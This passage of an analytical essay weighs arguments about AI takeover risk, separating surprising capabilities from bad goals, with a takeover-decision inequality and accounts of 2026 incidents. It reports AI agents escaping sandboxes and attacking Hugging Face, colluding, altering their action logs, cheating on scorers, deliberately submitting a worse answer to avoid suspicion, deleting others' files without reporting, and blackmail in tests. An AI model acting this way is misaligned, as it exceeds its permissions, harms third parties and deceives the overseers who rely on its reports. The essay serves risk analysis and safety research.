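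Barnett and colleagues also object to how the book handles evidence. Its supplement lists cases of real models behaving badly, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an antisemitic outburst by xAI's chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that these vices are rare, and human rather than alien. Yudkowsky and Soares do not accept millions of ordinary friendly conversations as evidence against their view, because they say a model that companies have repeatedly trained to sound friendly will do so whatever its motives are. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office means to poison everyone.

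The cookie comparison is not quite fair, because we know a great deal about colleagues and nobody has trained them to bring cookies. If two theories about a model's motives both predict that it will sound friendly, then its friendliness does not help us choose between them. The same problem weakens the book's claim, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Behaviour that fits several motives equally well cannot support so much confidence in the bad ones. Experiments like the one on o3 are more useful because they test situations where different motives would lead to different behaviour. That experiment could have found no growing preference for the grader, so at least part of the theory can be tested.

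Whether the motives are alien also matters less than both sides suggest. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a single human who became superintelligent might well cause a disaster too, because other people do not share all of that person's preferences. Wanting a high score is a very human motive, but it is not the one OpenAI intended.

Barnett and colleagues put more trust in trial and error. Developers released each generation of language models, found problems and fixed them, and the models became far easier to control. Yudkowsky and Soares say this works only until an AI is strong enough to win a fight with humanity, after which people could not recover from a serious mistake. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle range in which an AI, like Microsoft, is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and people can still correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares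 reply with a story about people who try to enslave dragons. It makes little difference how slowly the dragons grow up, because they will roast their masters once they are grown.

Barnett and colleagues say the dragons add nothing to the case, but Højmark and colleagues give a better reason for caution. When developers train a reward-seeking model to stop doing something bad, it may learn only that this grader disapproves of the behaviour in this setting. The motive could then remain after the behaviour stops. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skills arrived early, describes an incident of this general type. A model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Developers would have learned little from the score alone.

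### How wrong the goals would have to be

Even if training often produces unintended goals, they may not be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad would not be surprised by slight misalignment, like that of his tea-loving system, but he names two extreme forms that could be dangerous.

Let *G* be the extra value that a system sees in what it could achieve by disempowering humanity, and *D* how bad it considers the disempowerment itself. Leaving aside the risk of failure, a system that weighs outcomes this way has reason to disempower people only when *G* exceeds *D*. In "catastrophic underweighting", *D* is far too small. In "rapid swamping", the system cares so strongly about something else that an achievable amount of it makes *G* larger than *D*. The tea system does neither if the value it sees in tea soon levels off, because *G* then stays small however powerful the system becomes.

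Thorstad sees no good evidence that training leads to either extreme. The agents that hoarded keys and cut down trees were very simple, and he expects the range of possible mistakes to shrink as systems become more capable and train in more varied situations. When he suggested to GPT-4o that it might collect keys and ignore the chests, he got a reply explaining why that would defeat the purpose of the game.

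The emergent misalignment experiments weaken part of this reply. The model Thorstad consulted, which refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research, is the same GPT-4o that recommended enslaving humanity after training on 6,000 pieces of bad code. A model that grasps morality can evidently stop behaving decently after more training. Thorstad still has the stronger argument about degree, though. A model that sometimes talks about enslaving people would not necessarily accept humanity's ruin to achieve some other goal, and breaking a promise about a file-editing tool is far less extreme than accepting that ruin. The experiments show that training can produce goals developers did not choose, but not that these goals tend to be catastrophic.

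### Strange motives at intermediate power

Carlsmith accepts more of the book's argument than Thorstad does. He thinks it quite plausible that AIs built by current methods will have strange motives, and he grants that a system pursuing even slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would leave a world that people found nearly worthless. But he denies that anyone has to build such a system. He focuses mainly on AIs of intermediate power, which he hopes can do much of the work of making their successors safe. People would need these AIs to follow instructions safely, but wouldn't have to trust them to run the universe.

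For that purpose, an AI's vision of the ideal future matters less than whether it turns down opportunities to go rogue. Carlsmith compares the attitude he wants an AI to have to virtue, or to a rule against certain kinds of action. An AI with this attitude would not weigh *G* against *D*, just as an honest cashier does not consider whether to steal from the till. Its reasons for refusing could be unlike a person's, as long as it refused in every dangerous situation it actually met. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes that no human would make, and many are still reliable enough to use.

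Carlsmith takes some comfort from current models, which have mostly kept behaving well in situations at least somewhat different from those in training. He complains that people who worry about alignment often count bad behaviour as evidence and ignore good behaviour. When models do misbehave, he finds that it is mostly for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or protecting their own power or survival. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly alien goal.

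He admits that his proposal leaves hard problems. An AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover, and the stranger its motives are, the harder those gaps are to predict. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power, and wants people to do so only briefly, if at all. As he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an obedient AI is a better near-term aim than a perfectly benevolent one, but they expect attempts to build it to fail too.

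In the o3 experiment, the late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and 13 per cent of the time when it believed the opposite. An observer who saw only the first result might have thought the model had a firm rule against lying. If an AI's refusal to seize power depended on the grader in the same way, it would offer no protection once the AI concluded that nobody was grading. But those versions of o3 had no safety training, which is where developers try to instil such refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how well a finished model's refusals would hold.

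## Known flaws that unexpected power makes catastrophic

A company may know that its model's refusals are unreliable and still release it, because the model seems too weak for a lapse to matter much. If the company understands the flaw correctly and underestimates only the model's strength, the model could still do something terrible that it was always disposed to do. That would be a misalignment catastrophe rather than misuse or an accident, because nobody told the model to do it and the model did not do it by mistake.

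In an example of Carlsmith's, a man called Bob (not the Bob in Grace's example) learns to hack into bank accounts. Suppose Bob's friends have always known that he would take strangers' money if it were easy and safe. They put up with this because he doesn't know how, and the worst he has ever done is keep the change from a round of drinks. Once he can hack, he is a danger to strangers, even though his friends were right about his character.

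The numbered argument does not rule out a catastrophe caused by known flaws, because it covers only goals that the developers both foresaw and intended. This exception could matter more than the cases the argument covers. If most AI systems have flaws that their developers know about and tolerate, a capability surprise may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### How ability lowers the motive a takeover needs

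In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. An AI that has some reason to seek power will seek it only if it prefers doing so to everything else it could do.

An AI faces this choice only if it acts on plans, sticks to them and notices that there are ways to take power. It also has to care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a long enough period for the power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to steal extra computing power, even if it would help.

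Carlsmith compares an AI that meets these conditions to an employee deciding whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how likely she is to get away with it and how bad it would be to get caught. It also depends on how much she minds what she would have to do along the way, and how content she is with her job.

Carlsmith presents these factors in a diagram, but a simple inequality shows how they interact. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success if it tries to take over. Let *g* be how much better it considers a successful takeover than its best alternative, and *l* how much worse it considers a failed one. Let *i* be how much it minds the steps it would have to take. The AI has reason to try only if

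*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l* + *i*

Suppose *l* is 100 and *i* is 10, in whatever units the AI uses to compare outcomes. The table shows how large *g* must be at different chances of success.

| Chance of success | A takeover is worth trying only if *g* is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10,900 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 120 |
| 99% | about 11 |
| 99%, by a route the AI does not mind | about 1 |

Suppose the developers know that *g* is 200. They would like it to be lower, but they believe the AI has only about a 1 per cent chance of success, which gives it no reason to try. If the chance is really 50 per cent, the AI does have a reason to try, even though the developers misjudged only its capabilities.

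Most older writing about AI risk assumes an AI with what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Carlsmith points out that the argument depends heavily on this assumption. An AI that can take over easily has little reason to fear failure. If it also has many ways to take over, its scruples about particular methods offer little protection. An AI that refuses to lie, for example, may find a way that requires no lies. A slight preference for having taken over is then enough for it to try.

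This makes Thorstad's point about degrees of misalignment less reassuring, because how much misalignment is safe depends on how powerful the system is. But an AI may object to the result of a takeover as well as to the steps leading to it, and no choice of method avoids the result. The value of *g* already includes how bad the AI considers it to disempower people. If it considers this bad enough, *g* is zero or negative, and a takeover is not worth trying however likely it is to succeed. An unexpected ability can greatly reduce how bad an AI's goals have to be for it to attempt a takeover, but it can't make a takeover attractive to an AI that would rather people stayed in charge.

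Carlsmith divides the ways of preventing a takeover into "motivation control", which shapes an AI's goals, and "option control", which shapes what it can do. Societies use both against crime when they teach children that theft is wrong and also make it difficult. He thinks a similar mix will be useful for AI, especially for systems that are not yet superintelligent. A capability surprise directly threatens option control, because a barrier meant to hold the system may fail. Developers who know their system's goals are flawed and rely on limiting its options therefore have the most to lose if they have underestimated its capabilities.

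### Anthropic's reliance on limited abilities

A system's goals can improve while the risk from them grows. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, the model with the unexpectedly strong hacking skills, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, but also thought it probably posed more alignment risk than any earlier one. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but is hired for harder routes, where the extra danger can outweigh the extra care. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as great.

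In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic defends the new estimate in its *Risk Report* (2026) with several separate claims. It says its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. It also says that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about.

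Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it builds larger models. Bob's case combines two items from this document, since his friends knew about his flaw but underestimated what he could do with it.

METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have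 detected a higher risk.

The reviewers worked fairly quickly and only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review is evidence that the apparent safety of Anthropic's models depended more on weakness than on good goals, though not that the models have dangerous goals. The protection that weakness provides disappears once the models become capable enough.

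It is also hard to tell how weak a model is. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results looked like ordinary progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

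Evidence about an AI's goals is no stronger. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because it was trained to. Cotra thinks it is hard to say confidently how large the risk could be even a few months ahead.

### Flaws in models already in use

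Developers also release models with flaws that anyone can look up. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test runs each of its 25 scenarios five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the agent and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

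Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that models differ widely in how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Even the lowest rate would mean about 8,000 cases of cheating in a million similar runs.

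These figures do not measure how many models would seize power if they could. Some of the failures may come from carelessness, as with the agent that erased a user's drive, and most cheating on a small task is very different from wanting to disempower anyone. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such models are also a worry when the stakes are higher. That suspicion seems reasonable, but a test of ordinary tasks can't confirm it. The figures do show that companies sell systems whose behaviour visibly differs from what anyone wants, and that customers use them anyway. For most purposes this is sensible, because the cheating does limited harm.

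AISI found something similar in tests of hacking skill. All five models it checked had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Mythos Preview fits Anthropic's comparison with the mountain guide because it tried to cheat less often than the others, but a lapse by such a good hacker could do more damage.

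Anthropic has also described real incidents that came partly from flaws it already knew about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the models online. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in earlier system cards.

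This is close to Bob's case, but Anthropic misjudged what the models could reach, not how skilled they were. An unexpected opportunity can expose a known flaw as effectively as an unexpected skill can. The models also mistakenly believed they were in a simulation, which may explain part of what they did, since a system that thinks its target is imaginary may not realise that it is harming anyone.

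### Releasing a dangerous system knowingly

A misalignment catastrophe might involve no surprise. Developers could know that a system is powerful and has bad goals, and deploy it anyway because they expect to profit or think a competitor will deploy one if they don't.

People often compare humanity's position with that of chimpanzees. They argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so chimpanzees would have been wise to think twice before creating us. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

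His analogy with engineered chimpanzees is more useful here, because it puts people in the position of the makers. In it, several companies learn to engineer chimpanzees that are more intelligent than people. The animals do extremely valuable work, but everyone knows that they resent their keepers and would take control if they could. A company that keeps its chimpanzees locked up loses business to one that lets them run its laboratories. Each company keeps the profits from its own animals but shares the danger with the whole world. If the chimpanzees eventually take over, people will have known beforehand how intelligent they were and what they wanted.

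Carlsmith's main risk factors for dangerous deployment include competition, costs that fall on other people, and the number of organisations able to build such systems. He also includes deception by the systems, which is a different problem because it hides the flaw from developers.

Developers can sometimes slow down despite competition. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of summer 2026. But by then their systems had already broken into other people's computers, which suggests that known flaws had not been enough to make them slow down earlier.

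### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest of those incidents began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started running AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which they try to exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. ITPro reported that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their skills. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

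About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported an intrusion by AI agents without knowing whose they were. OpenAI then acknowledged that its own models had escaped their sandbox and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

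OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher examine what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not be exploited. These agents looked for another way to pass, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the answers alone would have been enough.

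The agents' attack on Hugging Face was misaligned behaviour, and both their abilities and their goals contributed to it. Nobody told them to attack, so it was not misuse. They recognised that the attack lay outside their task, so it was not an accident in the narrow sense either.

#### What was unexpected about the agents' abilities

The models' ability to hack should not have surprised anyone who followed the field. The attack used at least three previously unknown security flaws, and its details would have been hard to predict. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that expert assessments and several independent tests had already shown that the best models could carry out an attack of this kind. Epoch AI treats the models' decision to use that ability as a separate matter.

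The scale of the cooperation was much less expected. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes assuming at the start of the investigation that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several others. Instead, the agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some agents divided a large project into tasks and assigned them to the others.

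METR thinks the group achieved some things that even a long-running agent of similar skill probably could not have managed alone, but it is unsure how much the cooperation helped. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and their messages were sometimes a distraction.

The cooperation matters beyond this case because people may come to rely on AI systems to watch each other. Carlsmith doubts that a single superintelligent AI would necessarily be able to take over the world, partly because other powerful AIs would exist by then and could help contain it. He adds that this protection fails if the AIs work together. The agents in the ExploitGym test were far from superintelligent and had no plan to take over anything, but OpenAI had wrongly counted on their being separate.

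#### What was unexpected about their goals

The determination to pass the test was the most familiar part, since Højmark and colleagues had published their evidence of reward-seeking that same month. Agents had also knowingly exceeded their limits before. In a June progress report, METR (2026) rated earlier incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded what its user wanted, and gave breaking out of a sandbox as an example. AISI had a case much like the one at OpenAI, in which a model given a task that was accidentally impossible tried to access the systems running the test and set off a security alarm. But AISI published its findings only on 21 July, so they could not have served as a public warning.

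More agents acted unethically than before, and they went further. METR looked at 533 agents that were already using the shared messages some hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. They realised that the attack was unethical and unrelated to their assigned tasks, but they thought it would help the group.

This loyalty to the group was among the things that surprised Cotra most. Some agents agreed to experiments that might ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the result. An agent that cared only about its own score would have left the risk to another agent. Some volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose, but METR also found a general inclination to help other agents.

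Cotra was also surprised by how much effort the agents put into altering the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. In every case it saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but a person investigating the incident would have relied on the same records.

OpenAI may have unintentionally encouraged some of these tendencies. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) reports that in May OpenAI was training a model to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying when a task seems impossible. Developers have good reasons to want both qualities, but they produced results OpenAI did not want when agents willing to cheat faced a task that really was impossible.

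Agents had also been exchanging unauthorised messages during training since May, so the cooperation was not new in July. But OpenAI had not necessarily foreseen it. Patel writes that people there were still largely unaware of its extent. A flaw can surprise a company even when its own records show it, if nobody has read them.

#### How much the investigation can establish

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received a large amount of data, including about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. A small part of the relevant activity was missing, and the team could not question the unreleased model that played the main role. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing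 except where the report notes it.

The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier messages or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also did not establish how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the two questions that matter most for predicting a catastrophe.

Cotra places the incident more than halfway between the cheating of six months earlier and a full AI takeover. This is a personal impression, and no agreed scale exists for measuring it. The agents came closer to a takeover in their abilities and willingness to cross limits than in their ultimate goals. Their goals mostly concerned a test, and activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended on 12 July. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that they aimed for lasting power over people.

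The attack supports the objection about tolerated flaws, though on a small scale. Developers already knew that models cheat and sometimes ignore their limits, and had mostly regarded this as a nuisance. When hundreds of skilled agents worked together, the same tendency led to an attack on another company. But the agents' loyalty to each other was at least partly a surprise about their goals, so the attack was not purely a case of known flaws and unexpected power.

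### Six combinations of ability and goals

The table classifies a harmful AI system by whether its developers foresaw its ability and what they knew about its goals. "Known flaw" means they knew the goals were wrong and accepted this. Unforeseen goals may be harmless, but the last column assumes they are bad.

| | Goals as intended | Known flaw | Unforeseen goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability foreseen** | Misuse or accident that people had a chance to prepare for | Misalignment that developers knowingly risked, as with the engineered chimpanzees | Misalignment from a goal surprise, as with the telephone model |
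| **Ability not foreseen** | Misuse or accident for which people are unprepared, as when a thief exploits a model's unexpected hacking skills | Misalignment from a flaw that developers tolerated because the system seemed weak, as with Bob | Misalignment in which a new ability reveals a hidden goal, as with the hospital's waiting list |

Each cell lists only the risk that its combination adds. A thief can also misuse a system with flawed goals, and such a system can still make mistakes. The harm depends on how powerful the system is and, in the second and third columns, on how bad its goals are.

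Misalignment appears in both rows, so it can happen with or without a capability surprise. It appears in only two of the three columns, and a capability surprise does not move a system from one column to another.

The claim about surprising abilities therefore should not depend on whether anyone foresaw the system's goals. A misalignment catastrophe requires bad goals, whether or not anyone foresaw them, and a system's unexpected power does not show that it has them.

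## Arguments that pass from surprising abilities to surprising goals

The best-known public warning to mention surprising abilities is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 31,000 people signed it. The signatories wanted to step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". An emergent capability is one that appears as developers make a model larger, often without anyone training the model for it.

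### The pause letter

That phrase describes only what the models can do. A model can be huge, hard to see into and full of unexpected skills, and still use those skills only as people ask. But the letter also raises a larger fear when it asks whether we should develop minds that might replace us and whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

The letter implies that such systems will have bad goals but never states it. The institute wanted researchers to make AI "aligned, trustworthy, and loyal", among other things, which suggests that it did not take AI's loyalty for granted. A footnote also refers readers to Carlsmith's report and to books by Bostrom and Russell, who argue for the premise at length. Leaving the premise implicit is fair in a short public letter. A textbook has more room, and the AI Safety Book's *Single Agent Safety* lists surprising emergent capabilities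 among the difficulties of controlling AI but adds, as a separate point, that AI systems are prone to pursue goals in unintended and harmful ways.

The letter's best argument doesn't depend on predicting an AI's goals. The institute held that people should build powerful systems only when confident that the effects will be good, and that this confidence must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". This is close to Tarsney's argument from uncertainty. By this reasoning, an unexpected ability is a reason for caution, but not for expecting an AI to turn against people.

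Nine days later the institute answered critics in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). To show that the danger was real, it cited a drug-design model that researchers had used to design chemical weapons, a test in which people prompted GPT-4 to trick a human worker into solving a captcha, and a person who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. None of these is a case of an AI escaping control to pursue its own ends. The drug model shows potential misuse. The captcha test showed mainly that GPT-4 could deceive someone when prompted, and the suicide, terrible as it was, does not show that the chatbot was pursuing a goal.

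The institute also acknowledged that not all the signatories fully agreed with the letter. Some may have signed because they feared propaganda or unemployment, which the letter also mentions. The gap between emergent capabilities and a loss of control is a problem only for readers who take those capabilities as the reason to expect that loss.

### Steinhardt's essays on emergence

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to supply the missing step. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he started from the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), he named deception as one of two emergent capabilities that particularly worried him.

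But he defined deception as fooling a supervisor rather than doing the task "because doing so gets better (or equal) reward". A model that could fool its supervisor but never did would not be deceptive by this definition, so he was describing a disposition.

He used a small calculation to show how a gain in skill might bring it out. Suppose people rate a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, while a blatantly deceptive one gets 6.5 if nobody notices and 1 if somebody does. If *q* is the chance that nobody notices, deception earns more on average when

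6.5*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) > 6

which means that *q* must be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A model that would get away with it 90 per cent of the time never tries, and one that would get away with it 92 per cent of the time always does. (Steinhardt expects the real change to be smoother, because some questions are easier to cheat on than others.)

Here a tiny gain in ability, from 90 to 92 per cent, completely changes the behaviour. The model does whatever earns the higher rating at both levels, and at 92 per cent that means deceiving people. A model that objected to deceiving people would not deceive them even at 100 per cent. As in the earlier calculation about takeovers, skill determines whether the model acts on a motive it already had.

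Steinhardt himself wrote that a model might be able to work through complicated plans without using them for reward hacking, which means finding a loophole that scores well without doing what people wanted. He gave separate reasons to expect that it would use them this way, including that reinforcement learning scores a whole answer and so may lead the model to plan for a higher score. He thought it more likely than not that deception and planning would both lead to reward hacking in future models. Tests by Gray Swan and AISI show that this general kind of cheating has since become common.

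By October 2023 he had made the premise explicit, writing in *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse* that "emergence can lead systems to have unwanted drives." A drive here is a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes towards some outcome. For example, a chatbot that invents a fact has only made a mistake, unless it keeps trying to convince a doubtful user that the fact is true, which would show an unwanted drive.

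Steinhardt described two ways this could happen. A new ability may let a system score well in a way its designers had not thought of. In one experiment, a network trained to keep highway traffic moving fast blocked the on-ramps, which made traffic worse overall. It needed the ability to block them, but the score had been wrong from the start, as with the hospital's waiting list. Or a skill that was useful in training may carry over to situations where nobody wants it, much as well-fed cats keep hunting birds. In both cases, his premise about goals comes from how the system was rewarded or what it practised, not from the skill being unexpected.

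He describes the evidence inconsistently, saying early in the essay that Ethan Perez and colleagues discovered "novel unwanted capabilities" but later calling their findings tendencies. One finding was that a model trained to be helpful and harmless tended to agree with whatever opinions its user seemed to hold. "Tendency" is the better word, since nobody had doubted that a model could agree with people. The finding still helps his case, because the tendency appeared only in models with at least 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and then grew with size. Tendencies can therefore emerge with scale too, and seeing this happen gives more reason to watch for it than seeing only new skills appear.

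In *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* (2023), Steinhardt argued for emergent goals by analogy. An ant colony finds food and protects its nest although each ant follows simple rules, and bureaucracies tend to preserve and expand themselves regardless of what their founders intended. He expected neural networks to develop their own goals too, though he admitted that this was not yet common and that a network's neurons, unlike the people in a bureaucracy, are not agents. GPT-4 wrote the essay's examples and part of its argument, which one reader took as evidence that such systems are relatively easy to control.

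Across these essays, "emergent" describes capabilities, tendencies, drives and goals. Each use is accurate, but the shared word makes it easy to treat the many documented cases of emergent capabilities as evidence of emergent goals, which have been documented much less often.

### Two statements from 2026

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, separates what AI could do from what it would choose to do. He asks readers to imagine 50 million AI geniuses as a country inside a data centre. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and writes, "The key question, then, is the 'if it chose to' part".

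His account of what is surprising is almost the reverse of the pause letter's. He says AI's abilities have risen smoothly and predictably as developers added computing power. He finds AI's behaviour unpredictable, and his examples include obsessions, flattery, laziness, blackmail and cheating. These are mostly dispositions, so they bear directly on what such a country might choose to do.

Amodei's premise is that some of a model's strange behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. For instance, he imagines an AI that concludes it is playing a video game and can win only by eliminating all the other players. He thinks the risk is real, but he rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power and denies that first principles make the danger even probable. The weak point is that the behaviours he has examples of, such as laziness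 and flattery, are far milder than the extermination he fears, and he does not try to estimate how often training would produce anything so extreme.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is useful to compare with the pause letter because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and advised on the letter. According to the report, an AI having the abilities needed to undermine human control "is not sufficient" for people to lose control. The AI must also tend to use those abilities to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) already distinguished having such abilities from using them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats how often and why systems use them as a distinct part of assessing the risk.

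Even so, the 2026 report's table of capabilities still contains the old confusion between abilities and dispositions. It defines persuasion as an ability to convince people, but it defines deception as "behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others", and evading oversight is also defined as behaviour. A developer who found either of these behaviours in a model would have learned something about the model's dispositions, but might record it as a capability.

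### Abilities that power-seeking requires

A system can't seek power without certain abilities, notably planning and an understanding of its own situation, so these matter more than others. Carlsmith thought developers might get both without aiming for them, as "byproducts of sophistication", because a system may acquire them while learning to do hard enough tasks.

Discovering that a model can plan months ahead is different from discovering that it can repair code. Someone who was calm about AI because models could not plan has lost that reason. But harmless systems need the same abilities. A system that schedules a hospital's operations for the coming year has to plan, and it has to know some of its own limits to ask for help at the right moment. The discovery shows that the system could seek power but doesn't settle whether it would.

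The 2026 report cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find behaviours that people have rewarded by mistake. If this holds up, an unexpected gain in ability is a reason to expect more reward hacking. But reward hacking still depends on mistakes in the rewards, and it is usually far less serious than seizing power.

Planning is also hard to classify as either an ability or a disposition. A model that writes a long plan when asked has the ability to plan. If its developers find that it has been making long plans nobody asked for, they have also learned about a disposition, and they have reason to worry.

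### Surprise as evidence of poor understanding

A capability surprise might also be evidence against the developers' understanding of the system, rather than against the system itself. If they were wrong about what it can do, perhaps they do not understand it and are wrong about its goals too.

In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* (2022), Steinhardt compares AI developers unfavourably with Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor by piling up uranium in layers. With 56 layers the pile would do nothing, but with 57 it would have killed everyone nearby if left alone. Fermi knew from theory and measurement where the threshold lay, and he had cadmium rods ready to slow the reaction. Steinhardt concludes that AI researchers lack both a comparable theory and a comparable means of control, though he thinks they can develop them.

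Some invented numbers show how far a surprise should move us. Suppose the odds are even that the developers understand their system poorly. A capability surprise has a probability of 0.6 if they understand it poorly and 0.3 if they understand it well. The chance that the system has bad goals is 0.3 with poor understanding and 0.1 with good understanding. Before any surprise, the chance of bad goals is

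0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20

After a surprise, the chance that the developers understand the system poorly rises from one half to two thirds:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.67

The chance of bad goals is then

0.67 × 0.3 + 0.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23

So the surprise doubles the odds that the developers understand their system poorly, but raises the chance of bad goals only from 20 to about 23 per cent. Even proof of poor understanding would raise that chance to no more than 30 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

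| Assumption | Chance of bad goals before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Figures as above | 20% | 23% |
| Developers who understand their system well are rarely surprised (0.06 instead of 0.3) | 20% | 28% |
| Three independent surprises instead of one | 20% | 28% |
| Poor understanding makes bad goals twice as likely (0.6 instead of 0.3) | 35% | 43% |
| Systems with bad goals tend to hide their abilities, so a surprise is 90% likely if the goals are bad | 20% | 34% |

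Surprises should be counted separately only if they have separate causes. Mythos Preview's skills at repairing and exploiting software came from the same general improvements, so they should count as closer to one surprise than two.

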